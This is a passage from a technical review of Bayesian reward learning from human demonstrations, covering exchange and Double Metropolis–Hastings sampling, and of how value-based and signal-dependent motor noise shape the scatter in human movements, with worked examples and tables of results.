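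In the reaching task the omission is fatal. The reward at the target is zero for every $w$, so the maximum of $\exp(\beta R)$ is always 1, and using the maximum is the same as ignoring $Z$. Suppose the model itself generates $N$ reaches with a true weight $w^*$. Their expected squared distances add up to $Nd/(2\beta w^*)$, and the two likelihoods at that value are

$$L_{\max}(w)=\exp\left(-\frac{Nd\,w}{2w^*}\right),\qquad L_{\text{exact}}(w)\propto w^{Nd/2}\exp\left(-\frac{Nd\,w}{2w^*}\right)$$

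β has dropped out of both, so a more consistent demonstrator does not help. With 50 reaches on a table and a flat prior over positive weights, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.02 $w^*$. The maximum gives a mean of 0.02 $w^*$, and more data pushes it closer to zero. The optimized trajectories of Xu and colleagues fail in the same way because the gradient of the logarithm of the maximum is the gradient at the best trajectory.

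Fixing the length of θ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person minds sideways misses and misses in depth equally. After ten typical reaches, using the maximum makes it seem about 19 times as likely that only sideways misses matter as that both matter equally. The method is safe when all candidate rewards have equally wide peaks, for example when only the target's location is unknown and no boundary is near.

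### Double Metropolis–Hastings

Statisticians have found a way to make $Z$ cancel exactly. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues adds an artificial data set to each step of the chain over θ:

1. Propose new parameters θ′.
2. Draw an auxiliary data set from the model with parameters θ′, with as many trajectories as the real one.
3. Accept θ′ with a probability that depends on how well θ′ fits the real data compared with θ, and on how well θ fits the auxiliary data compared with θ′.

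For one demonstration τ, one auxiliary trajectory $y$ and a symmetric proposal, the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\theta')\exp(\beta R_{\theta'}(\tau))}{P(\theta)\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))}\cdot\frac{\exp(\beta R_\theta(y))}{\exp(\beta R_{\theta'}(y))}\right\}$$

Each parameter value's normalizer now appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the normalizers cancel. The second fraction is a single-sample importance-sampling estimate of $Z(\theta)/Z(\theta')$. This estimate is very noisy, but the chain still has exactly the right stationary distribution.

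The cup example confirms this. With the demonstration at 0° and β = 1, the ratio for a move from vertical to horizontal is $\exp(6s')$, where $s'$ is the auxiliary angle. This is never below 1, so the algorithm always accepts the move. The ratio for the reverse move is $\exp(-6s')$, which gives an average acceptance rate of 5.2% over the angles that the vertical reward predicts. The chain therefore spends 1/1.052 of its time at the horizontal reward, or 95%, which matches the correct belief.

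The exchange algorithm needs exact draws from the model, which are rarely available for trajectories. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Faming Liang proposed in 2010, instead uses the last state of a second Metropolis chain. An outer chain moves through reward parameters, and at each of its steps an inner chain moves through trajectories. Hoegerman and Losey applied this method to reward learning. Their inner chain starts at a randomly chosen demonstration and repeatedly perturbs it, accepting or rejecting each change based on the difference in reward under the proposed parameters θ′.

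*Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Park and Haran, 2017) classifies the method as asymptotically inexact. Even if the outer chain runs forever, the result is not exactly the posterior unless the inner chain's length also goes to infinity. The extreme case shows that the error is toward the prior. With one demonstration and no inner steps, the auxiliary trajectory equals the demonstration and everything except the prior cancels, so the learner learns nothing from the demonstration.

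Park and Haran suggest making the number of inner steps proportional to the size of the data, for example five times as large, and then checking that doubling the number of steps hardly changes the answer. They also describe an exact alternative, the adaptive exchange algorithm, which draws auxiliary data from a growing store of earlier samples. This can take a lot of memory, but if the model depends on the data through a few summary numbers, the algorithm needs to store only those. Models whose rewards are linear in a few features have this property.

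### One auxiliary trajectory used K times

With $K$ demonstrations, the exchange algorithm needs $K$ auxiliary trajectories. In Murray and colleagues' Gaussian test, every algorithm required as many exact draws as there were observations. Hoegerman and Losey's printed formula and pseudocode use only one auxiliary trajectory, inside the product over all $K$ demonstrations, so that trajectory's reward difference counts $K$ times.

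Detailed balance fails for $K$ greater than 1, even if the inner chain is perfect. The normalizers cancel in the formula because $Z(\theta)^K$ and $Z(\theta')^K$ appear on both sides, but drawing one trajectory contributes only one factor of $1/Z(\theta')$, so the formula does not match how the algorithm generates the data.

A reaching task with two candidate weights, 1 and 2 per cm², shows how much this can matter. In this example, β = 1, the candidates have equal prior probability, and the reaches have a mean squared distance of 0.5 cm², as a weight of 2 predicts. The acceptance rates of a chain that jumps between the two weights have a closed form.

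| Number of demonstrations | Belief in the weight of 2, K auxiliary reaches | Belief in the weight of 2, one reach used K times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% |
| 10 | 87% | 51% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 49% |

The middle column shows the exact posterior. In the right-hand column, the learner learns nothing from additional demonstrations, because the randomness of a single auxiliary reach, multiplied by $K$, overwhelms the evidence.

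The error shrinks as the jumps get smaller. For very small changes in θ, the chain's average drift depends only on the mean reward difference of the auxiliary data, which is the same for $K$ copies of one draw as for $K$ separate draws. In this task, the changes must be much smaller than $w/K$. For three demonstrations, $w/K$ is a third of $w$, so this is easy to arrange. For 50, it is 2% of $w$, while the posterior is about 14% of $w$ wide, so the chain would move very slowly. Hoegerman and Losey propose values of θ′ near θ and used three demonstrations in their simulations, so the error there may have been modest. Running the inner chain $K$ times fixes the problem but takes $K$ times as much computation.

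Alquier and colleagues give a general bound on the error from using an approximate acceptance rule. If the exact chain converges quickly from any starting point and the approximate acceptance ratio is close to the exact one on average, the approximate chain stays close to the posterior however long it runs. They also analyze a version of the exchange algorithm that averages the estimated ratio over several auxiliary data sets, and show that its error falls as the number of data sets grows.

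### Tests with simulated and real people

Hoegerman and Losey simulated robot arms pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each reward traded off two features, such as the distance the box moved and the distance the arm traveled. For each task they created 100 simulated people with random θ, who each gave three demonstrations. They tested β = 5 and β = 25 because, in preliminary runs, simulated people with β below that range acted almost at random and those with β above it always chose the best trajectory.

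Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in θ in every task at both values of β, and ignoring $Z$ had the highest. For pushing with β = 5, paired tests against Double Metropolis–Hastings gave these results:

| Alternative | t(99) | Reported p | Mean difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ignored | 7.8 | < .001 | 0.78 |
| Uniform samples | 3.0 | < .05 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 3.7 | < .001 | 0.37 |

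The last column is $t$ divided by the square root of 100, which measures the advantage relative to how much it varied between simulated people. The gain over ignoring $Z$ is large, and the gains over the other two methods are moderate.

The experiment simulated people by sampling demonstrations from the Boltzmann model. It therefore shows which method best inverts the model when demonstrations follow it, but not whether the model describes real people.

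The user study had ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. They physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks: pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, handing over coffee, and pushing a box. Before each set of corrections, they watched the ideal motion for a given θ, so the researchers knew what the robot should learn.

Hoegerman and Losey analyzed the corrections both as independent and as a sequence. Because people often fix what went wrong in their previous correction, the second analysis scored the whole sequence and penalized the distance between successive trajectories. It had lower error, with F(1,29) = 10.1. They report p < .001, but this F corresponds to a p of about 0.0035. They also seem to have treated 30 combinations of person and task as separate units, given the 29 degrees of freedom, although only ten people took part.

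In the sequence analysis, Double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error than every alternative and led to better robot trajectories (p < .001 for each comparison). This result is more informative because the corrections contained real human variability. If the auxiliary sample is a whole sequence of corrections, the result also avoids the problem of the reused trajectory, because there is only one data set and one normalizer. But all four methods assume the Boltzmann model, so the better performance of one is still weak evidence for the model itself.

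In the cup example, Double Metropolis–Hastings took only 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of iterations, but that example has one dimension. A trajectory with 350 action dimensions needs a much longer inner chain than a single angle, and Park and Haran identify the inner chain as the main bottleneck for large data.

### Later Bayesian methods

Statisticians continue to use and refine these algorithms. *Bayesian inference for the automultinomial model with an application to landcover data* (2026) uses Double Metropolis–Hastings for a spatial model. *Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC* (2026) analyzes the errors of adaptive chains for likelihoods that have the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model.

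Some recent work on reward learning avoids the second intractable integral by modeling single actions. When a person chooses from a short list of actions, the normalizer at each step is a short sum, so an ordinary Markov chain over rewards is enough. However, every new reward still requires new long-run action values. *Walking the Values* addresses this problem by sampling mainly in the space of action values and converting them to rewards afterward. Its chain uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still probable values.

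*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such chains to decide which demonstration to request next. The chain restarts after every demonstration and runs for 100 warm-up steps and 200 to 1,000 further steps. The paper also tests variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes an improved variational method for the same purpose.

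*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) keeps the trajectory-level model but restricts the rewards to one per goal. Because the normalizer $Z$ for each goal is hard to estimate, it trains a network to predict the distribution over goals directly from a trajectory. If the training trajectories follow the Boltzmann model for known goals, the network can account for $Z$ without computing it. How accurate its predictions are then depends on how closely real demonstrations resemble the training trajectories.

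## Value-based noise and motor noise in human movement

All the methods so far use the Boltzmann model, in which people's movements vary less when mistakes have worse consequences. This variation is called value-based noise. Researchers who measure movement have found another source of variation, motor noise, which arises in the nerves and muscles that carry out a command. Motor noise depends on the size of the command, not on the movement's value. Both kinds of noise can produce a Gaussian distribution of landing points around a target, so a single distribution isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in how the distribution changes with the stakes, the distance and the time allowed.

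### Noise that grows with the command

In 1979 Richard Schmidt and colleagues proposed the impulse-variability theory, which holds that a muscle's push varies more as it gets stronger. In *Movement time, movement distance, and movement accuracy*, Schmidt (1994) conceded that three critics' data contradicted the theory's detailed predictions, but argued that the same data showed movement time to be by far the main influence on timing errors.

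Recordings of motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscles, support the idea that motor noise is signal-dependent, meaning that its standard deviation grows in proportion to the command. The standard deviation of these neurons' firing rate rises with the mean rate and is typically 10% to 25% of it.

The minimum-variance theory of 1998 starts from this one assumption and proposes that, among all movements of a given duration, people choose the one whose endpoint varies least. Abrupt movements need large commands, which are noisy, so the least variable movement is smooth. The theory reproduces the bell-shaped speed profile of real reaches, and the predicted profile hardly changes when the simulated arm's inertia doubles or halves. It also reproduces Fitts's law, under which reach time grows with the logarithm of the distance divided by the target's width.

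A simple calculation shows why slower movements are more accurate. Suppose a hand covers a distance $L$ in $n$ equal steps, without feedback, and the noise in each step has a standard deviation of $k$ times the step's length. The endpoint variance is

$$n\left(\frac{kL}{n}\right)^2=\frac{k^2L^2}{n}$$

With $L$ = 30 cm, $k$ = 0.1 and 36 steps, the standard deviation is 0.5 cm. Halving the standard deviation requires 144 steps, so the movement has to last four times as long.

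Sensing adds noise of its own. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) use a model in which the state evolves as

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t+\xi_t+\sum_i\varepsilon_{i,t}\,C_iu_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is noise that does not depend on the command, each $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is a standard Gaussian random variable, and the matrices $C_i$ set how much noise each unit of command adds. A second equation of the same kind describes how the person observes the state. In it, sensory noise grows with the size of what the person senses, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law.

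The plan itself also varies from one movement to the next. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2020) analyzed recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for large and small targets. The recordings indicated that the variability of the plans depends on target size, which would not be expected if all the variability in movement arose during execution. The paper argues that signal-dependent noise is therefore not the only cause of Fitts's law.

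### Feedback corrects the errors that matter

People correct many errors before a movement ends, so experimenters measure the scatter that remains after correction. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) models a person as a controller that minimizes expected task error plus effort, given noisy senses and noisy muscles. A commentary, *Optimal strategies for movement* (Scott, 2002), describes the paper's simplest example, in which two control signals must add up to 2. The least effortful plan is to set each to 1. If noise turns them into 1.3 and 0.7, the sum is still 2, and a correction would take effort and add noise for no benefit. If they become 1.3 and 1.1, the best correction lowers both by a similar amount, rather than returning each to 1.

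Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle, and they derive it for a broad class of tasks in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state $x$, and let $D$ be the effort cost. The best command is

$$u=-\Big(D+\sum_iC_i^\top\,\nabla^2J\,C_i\Big)^{-1}G^\top\nabla J$$

The controller does not correct a deviation that leaves the slope of $J$ unchanged, because the command stays the same. Signal-dependent noise enters through the sum inside the brackets, where it acts like an additional effort penalty. This penalty is largest where errors are heavily penalized, because $\nabla^2J$ is large there.

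In one of their simulations, two hands start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. The hands always end up close together, but their final location varies a lot from trial to trial. A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the person corrects 80% of any error in the gap between the hands but leaves the sum of their positions uncorrected, and each hand then picks up noise of variance $v$. After ten steps, the variance of the gap is $2.08v$, while that of the sum is $20v$.

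Todorov and Jordan also tested the idea on people by reanalyzing an experiment in which eight participants either moved through sequences of six targets or traced smooth curves on a table. For each block of ten trials, they divided the difference between the largest and smallest positional variance along the middle of the path by the mean variance. This index was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. People's paths varied more between targets than at them, whereas a traced curve constrains the hand everywhere. The average paths in the two conditions did not match, so this comparison is less direct than the one in their main experiment, which used 5 targets along a path in one condition and 21 in the other. For the main experiment, they built controllers that tracked each observed average path. The controller for the 5-target condition had uniformly higher variance because the movement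 was faster, but its variance did not rise and fall between targets as people's did.

The size of the scatter is a weaker test than its pattern, because Todorov and Jordan chose the levels of motor and sensory noise to make the overall variability roughly match the data. In most of their simulations, the motor noise has a standard deviation of 40% of the command and changes every 10 milliseconds, so much of it averages out.

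### Where the two accounts disagree

In the reaching task, the Boltzmann variance is $1/(2\beta w)$, so quadrupling the weight $w$ halves the standard deviation, for example from 0.5 cm to 0.25 cm. If the scatter comes from motor noise instead, it stays at 0.5 cm as long as the motor commands don't change. The person can reduce it only by changing the commands, for instance by moving more slowly or correcting more strongly. An experimenter who raises the stakes should therefore also record how long the movements take.

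The two-step example separates the accounts without any change in stakes. When the hand starts at 9, both commands average −4, yet the Boltzmann model predicts less variance for the second. Signal-dependent noise depends only on the size of the command, so the two variances are equal. If the standard deviation is 10% of the command, both are about 0.16. (Noise this small changes the best commands by less than 2%.)

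| | Value-based noise | Signal-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of first command | 0.556 | 0.16 |
| Variance of second command, given the position | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Variance of position after first move | 0.556 | 0.16 |
| Variance of position after second move | 0.222 | 0.17 |
| Variance of first command from a start at 18 | 0.556 | 0.64 |

β sets the overall level in one column and the noise percentage sets it in the other, but neither changes the pattern down the column. Value-based noise makes the positions converge as the hand nears the target, while signal-dependent noise leaves their variance almost constant here.

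The difference in the last row may be the easiest to test. Starting twice as far from the target doubles the commands, which doubles the standard deviation of signal-dependent noise. The curvature of a quadratic cost is the same everywhere, so the Boltzmann variance does not change. In *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement*, Manohar, Muhammed and colleagues (2019) measured saccades (rapid eye movements) to targets 4, 8 and 12 degrees away, and the endpoints scattered most for the farthest target. A Boltzmann model could fit this result by assuming that people care less about precision when a target is far away, but nothing in the task suggests that they do.

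### Aiming to allow for one's own scatter

If scatter comes from the motor system, a sensible person should plan for it. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested whether people do. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (2013) describes the task, in which participants reached rapidly for a touch screen that showed two partly overlapping circles. Touching the green circle earned a reward, touching the red one incurred a penalty, and touching anywhere else had no effect. Someone who aims at the center of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one by accident, so it is better to aim slightly farther from the red circle.

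A version with strips instead of circles has an exact answer. Let the green strip run from −1 to 1 cm and earn 1 point, let everything to its left cost 5 points, and let landing points have a standard deviation σ around the aim point $m$. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the expected gain is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-m}{\sigma}\right)-6\,\Phi\left(\frac{-1-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m=\tfrac12\sigma^2\ln6$. The best aim is 0.22 cm to the right of center when σ = 0.5 cm and 0.90 cm to the right when σ = 1 cm. A person whose scatter doubled from 0.5 to 1 cm would earn 0.12 points per reach with the old aim and 0.37 with the new best aim.

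In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010), participants' average landing points shifted away from the penalty circle whether it was above, below, left or right of the target, in qualitative agreement with the plan that earns the most. People make similar allowances for time. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) used targets whose value fell steadily to zero over time, so participants had to balance speed against accuracy. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

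However, people can earn close to the maximum without knowing their own scatter well. In the strip example with σ = 0.5 cm, any aim between 0.1 and 0.35 cm earns at least 98% of the maximum. The 2013 paper makes the same general point, that these studies are not very sensitive tests of whether people know their own scatter. People also fail at some versions of the task. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal when the gain function is asymmetric* (2015) concerns actions that people have to time well, such as a ski jumper's take-off, where jumping late can be much worse than jumping early.

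The shifts still pose a problem for a Boltzmann model of landing points. All points in the green strip have the same reward, so the model spreads landings evenly across the strip, right up to the edge of the penalty region. The average landing point within the strip is therefore its center, however large the penalty. A model gets the safety margin right only if it applies the Boltzmann rule to aim points, scores them by expected reward, and adds motor noise afterward.

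*Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018) uses a model of this kind. Participants have limited time to plan, so they choose an aim point with some randomness that favors high expected reward, and execution adds roughly Gaussian noise to it. For the reaching task with a quadratic cost, the variances add:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{2\beta w}+\sigma_m^2$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the motor noise. If each part contributes half of a total variance of 0.25 cm², quadrupling $w$ lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 cm to 0.40 cm, compared with 0.25 cm for purely value-based noise. No stakes, however high, can bring it below 0.35 cm unless the commands change.

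### Where the accounts agree

Both accounts predict more scatter in directions that don't affect the task, but the motor account needs feedback to produce this pattern, as in the two-hand task. In the earlier two-muscle example, where only the sum of the commands matters, the Boltzmann variance is 0.22 for the sum and 2 for the difference. Independent motor noise of equal size in the two muscles gives the sum and the difference the same variance. Elongated scatter at the end of a long movement therefore fits both accounts, but scatter early in the movement, before any correction, could distinguish them.

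Under one condition the two accounts coincide completely. Suppose the noise is additive, meaning that its size does not depend on the command, and that it acts through the same channels as the command, with covariance Σ per unit of time. Take as the reference measure $p_0$ the distribution of movements that this noise would produce in a body without any commands. A controller turns $p_0$ into a new distribution $q$. In continuous time, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them depends only on the commands $u$:

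$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\tfrac12\int u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u\,dt\right]$$

This has the same form as an effort cost. Let $S(\tau)$ be the rest of the cost, such as the penalty for missing the target, and let the effort cost be $\tfrac12u^\top Du$ per unit of time. If

$$D=\frac1\beta\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

then the total expected cost is $\mathbb{E}_q[S]+\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p_0)$. The distribution that minimizes this sum is $p_0(\tau)\exp(-\beta S(\tau))/Z$, which is the Boltzmann model. A perfectly rational person with noisy muscles then produces exactly the same trajectories as a Boltzmann-rational person who decides noisily. Control theorists know $D=\Sigma^{-1}/\beta$ as the path integral control condition.

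The equivalence requires short time steps. The two-step example satisfies the condition if each move has additive noise of variance 1, yet its predictions disagree badly. The table shows the same movement split into more, shorter steps, with the total duration, noise and costs held fixed.

| Number of steps | Variance of last move under Boltzmann, as a share of the motor noise | Endpoint variance, Boltzmann | Endpoint variance, best controller with motor noise |
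|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.222 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 71% | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 200 | 96% | 0.222 | 0.227 |

In the Boltzmann model, the person can suppress an error before it happens, but incurs a penalty for doing so. A controller can correct the error only in the next time step, after it has happened. With very short time steps, this delay disappears, and the two models no longer differ in this respect. Real feedback takes time, however. Most of Todorov and Jordan's simulations include a delay of 50 milliseconds, which remains regardless of the time step.

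Under this condition, motor noise alone can also make scatter depend on value. Quadrupling the endpoint weight in the example lowers the endpoint variance from 0.222 to 0.061 in both accounts. The muscle noise is unchanged, but the person corrects errors more strongly because they are penalized more heavily. A drop in endpoint scatter at higher stakes therefore does not by itself show that the noise depends on value.

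Human motor noise does not meet the condition, because its covariance changes with the command. The condition also relates noise to effort in the wrong direction, because $D$ is the inverse of Σ and noisier muscles therefore get a smaller effort penalty. If one muscle has twice the noise of another, the condition implies that the noisier one should do four times as much of the work. With signal-dependent noise and no other penalty on effort, total variance is lowest when the noisier muscle does a quarter as much work as the other. An arm that receives no command has no signal-dependent noise, so noise alone does not produce a range of movements that could serve as $p_0$.

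### Does reward reduce the noise?

Saccades are good for testing whether reward affects noise, because they end before visual feedback can guide them. In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, Manohar, Chong and colleagues (2015) had 39 healthy people look from one disc to another as fast as they could. A distracting disc lit up 80 milliseconds before the target did. Before each trial, a recorded voice announced the maximum reward (0, 10 or 50 pence), and the payment depended on how quickly the person's gaze reached the target.

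As the reward rose from 0 to 50 pence, average peak speed rose from 452 to 474 degrees per second and reaction time fell from 281 to 271 milliseconds. Participants also looked at the distractor less often, and their movement endpoints scattered less (p = 0.027). Those whose speed rose most also had the largest drop in scatter. If noise grows with the motor command and nothing else changes, faster movements should scatter more.

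Manohar and colleagues explain the result with a second command that reduces noise, at a cost equal to its square. The person chooses the force of the movement and its precision together to maximize

$$\text{reward}\times\text{discount for delay}\times\text{probability of success}-\text{cost of both commands}$$

A higher reward makes it worth the effort to move both faster and more precisely. The resulting noise is value-based, but reducing it takes effort, and part of it can remain beyond anyone's control. In the Boltzmann model, by contrast, higher stakes reduce the noise automatically.

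They also compared 19 people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, with 22 people of similar age. Reward had less effect on the patients' speed, reaction time and errors. The evidence for endpoint scatter is unclear, because the reported F(1,80) = 0.32 corresponds to a p of about 0.57, not the reported 0.077.

#### Which noise changes

In 2019, Manohar, Muhammed and colleagues tested how reward makes saccades more precise. Each of the 21 participants made 810 saccades for the same three rewards. Endpoint scatter again fell while speed rose, though the effect was weak (p = 0.037). They then tested whether the eye's position partway through a saccade predicted where it landed. If reward only scaled down the noise, this correlation would stay the same. Instead it fell, as expected if reward strengthened corrections during the movement, so that errors along the way no longer carried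 through to the end. Because vision is too slow to guide these corrections, they must rely on the brain's internal copy of the command.

The researchers used a model of the saccade system to estimate the sources of noise separately. As the reward rose from 0 to 50 pence, the estimated strength of the internal feedback rose from 57.5 to 73.3 per second, although the second estimate has a standard error of 12.3. Planning noise fell from 5.4% to 4.6%. Reward had no significant effect on noise in the neurons that drive the eye muscles, the last stage of the motor system. The changes in planning and corrections are consistent with both the 2018 model of aim points and optimal feedback control.

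Studies of arm movements also suggest that reward affects feedback control. *Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions* (2022) found that higher rewards led to faster reaches and to stronger corrections when people's arms were pushed off course. *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* (2023) tested seven feedback loops, from fast reflexes to slower responses. Reward did not affect the fastest ones. In the others, its earliest effect was to make corrections stronger rather than quicker.

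People may also stiffen their arms. *The dissociable effects of reward on sequential motor behavior* (2022) cites studies that linked faster rewarded reaches to greater arm stiffness. It also notes that in most earlier work on saccades and single reaches, reward made movements faster while accuracy stayed about the same. This is still better than the usual trade-off, in which faster movements are less accurate, but Manohar and colleagues found that reward improved both speed and accuracy.

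*Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy, whereas task-relevance and meaningful images do not* (2022) reproduced the joint improvement in a saccade task with a distractor, where money made people faster and more accurate. The chance to obtain information they needed made them faster but less accurate, and the chance to see a face affected neither speed nor accuracy. In a second experiment, which mixed trials with and without a distractor, reward did not improve accuracy. Accuracy here meant choosing the target over the distractor, so these results concern decisions more than motor noise.

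#### How much should scatter fall?

The size of the reward effect is a problem for a Boltzmann model with a fixed β. People still aim at the target when they can win nothing, so hitting it must be worth some amount to them, $r_0$ pence. If the value of precision is proportional to $r_0$ plus the money on offer, the scatter (standard deviation) is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r_0+\text{pence}}$. When $r_0$ is below 3.3 pence, the scatter should more than halve between 0 and 10 pence. When $r_0$ is above 3.3 pence, going from 10 to 50 pence should reduce the scatter by a larger factor than going from 0 to 10.

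Manohar and colleagues found neither pattern in 2019. The overall effect was weak, with a significant drop between 0 and 10 pence but none between 10 and 50. The model could still fit if 50 pence felt hardly better than 10. Gaze also only had to come within 3 degrees of the target's center, and Manohar and colleagues show that their precision-cost model predicts diminishing returns when accuracy requirements are loose. But the data don't support the common assumption that multiplying the reward by five has the same effect as multiplying β by five.

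Reward can also affect variability through learning. *Effect of Extrinsic Reward on Motor Plasticity during Skill Learning* (2025) found that people who trained for a reward learned faster, and that the responses of their resting muscles to stimulation of the motor cortex became less variable early in training. This change in the nervous system was measured while participants were not choosing movements. *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* (2019) models how the variability of reaches depends on whether recent attempts succeeded. Reaches toward the same target for the same reward can therefore be more variable at some times than at others, which a Boltzmann model with one β and one reward function cannot represent.

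## Inferring costs from movement with an explicit model of motor noise

If part of the scatter in people's movements comes from noise in their nerves and muscles, a method that treats all the scatter as choice will misjudge what they want. The alternative is to model the noise explicitly, assuming that people act as well as possible on what they sense and that noise in their senses and muscles produces the scatter.

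### Motor noise mistaken for a preference

In the earlier example, the hand is 9 units from the target with one command left, an effort weight of 1 and an endpoint weight of 4. The best command is −7.2 without motor noise, but −6 when the noise has a standard deviation of half the command's size. With that noise, the hand moves by −6 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the hand starts 18 units away, the average movement and its standard deviation both double.

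An analyst who sees the movements but not the commands could fit either model. The Boltzmann model can match the average movement by adjusting the ratio of the two weights, and the variance by adjusting β.

| | Start at 9 | Start at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the movement | 9 | 36 |
| Boltzmann fit: effort weight divided by endpoint weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boltzmann fit: β times endpoint weight | 0.074 | 0.019 |
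| Noise model: effort weight divided by endpoint weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noise model: standard deviation divided by command | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true ratio of the weights is 0.25. The Boltzmann fit makes the person look twice as averse to effort as they are, because it attributes their caution about imprecise commands to a dislike of effort. It also implies that the person cares only a quarter as much about the target when they start twice as far away. The noise model gives the same correct answer for both distances.

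Even with a noise model, the analyst can infer only the relative sizes of the costs, because multiplying every cost by ten changes neither the average optimal movement nor its scatter. The analyst can therefore learn how the person trades effort against accuracy, but not how much either matters in absolute terms.

The inference also assumes that people know how noisy they are. If the person in the example believes their noise is 25% of the command when it is really 50%, they will choose a command of −6.9. An analyst who measures the noise correctly and assumes that the person planned for it will infer an effort weight of 0.25 instead of 1. Aiming experiments do not rule out such misjudgments of noise, since people can earn close to the maximum with only a rough idea of their own scatter.

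### A likelihood that tracks the person's belief

In 2021, Schultheis and colleagues derived a likelihood for models with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, and signal-dependent noise in both muscles and senses.

The person never sees the state $x_t$ directly. They hold a belief $b_t$ about it, act on that belief, and correct it with each noisy observation $y_t$:

$$u_t=-K_tb_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=Fb_t+Gu_t+M_t(y_t-Ob_t)$$

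The controller gain $K_t$ sets how strongly the person responds to what they believe. The filter gain $M_t$ sets how much they trust a new observation over their prediction, and the matrix $O$ describes which parts of the state they can sense. In the full model, the belief also drifts randomly.

The researcher records only the states. Their likelihood is a product over time steps:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)$$

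Each factor is a density over the next state alone and integrates to one by construction, so there is no need to compute an integral over all trajectories. The difficult computation is now the control problem, which the algorithm must solve again for every candidate θ.

Each factor depends on the whole history $x_{1:t}$ because the researcher cannot see the belief that drives the next command. Earlier movements carry information about it. The algorithm therefore keeps a running Gaussian estimate of what the person believes, and works as follows:

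1. For the current θ, compute the controller and the filter. Signal-dependent noise makes each depend on the other, so the algorithm fixes the filter and computes the controller backward in time, then fixes the controller and computes the filter forward, and repeats until both settle.
2. Combine the current state with the estimate of the person's belief to predict the next state and the next belief jointly.
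3. Replace that joint distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This step, called moment matching, is necessary because the motor noise multiplies a Gaussian random variable by the command, which depends on the belief and is also uncertain.
4. Read off the density of the state that the researcher recorded. Then condition on that state to update the estimate of the person's belief, and return to step 2.

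Suppose a hand is 10 cm from a target at zero, and the researcher estimates, with a variance of 1 cm², that the person believes it is 9 cm away. The controller gain is 0.5 and the filter gain is 0.3. The standard deviation is 20% of the command for motor noise and 1 cm for sensory noise. The predicted next position is 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 cm. Its variance is 1.07 cm², of which 0.82 comes from motor noise and 0.25 from the researcher's uncertainty about the person's belief. The predicted next belief is 4.8 cm.

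If the hand is then at 4.5 cm, the likelihood factor is 0.24 per cm. The hand moved farther than expected, which suggests that the person thought it was farther from the target and gave a larger command. The estimate of their belief therefore rises from 4.8 to 4.9 cm.

Moment matching is least accurate when the researcher cannot tell which way the person is pushing. The true distribution then has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The error was very small in a simulated reaching task, where Schultheis and colleagues compared the approximate distribution with 10,000 simulated movements and found an average divergence of 0.0016 per time step. When they replaced the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size, the divergence was 6.05, mainly because constant noise makes the early part of the movement too variable.

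### Recovering known costs

To measure accuracy, Schultheis and colleagues simulated a person who moves one joint to a target. The cost is the squared final distance from the target plus penalties on final velocity, final force and effort. They fixed the weight on distance at 1 to set the scale, and the method estimated the other three weights. For each setting of the weights, they simulated 100 movements and repeated the estimation ten times.

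| Noise assumed during inference | Error in the logarithm of the weights |
|---|---|
| Grows with the command, as in the simulation | 0.027 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 |
| Constant, at the simulation's average level | 0.702 |

If these are natural logarithms, the errors correspond to about 3%, a factor of 6 and a factor of 2. The analyst in the last row has the advantage of knowing the correct average noise level, which an analyst with real data could not know without already knowing the costs. The inferred weights are still badly wrong, so it matters when in the movement the noise occurs.

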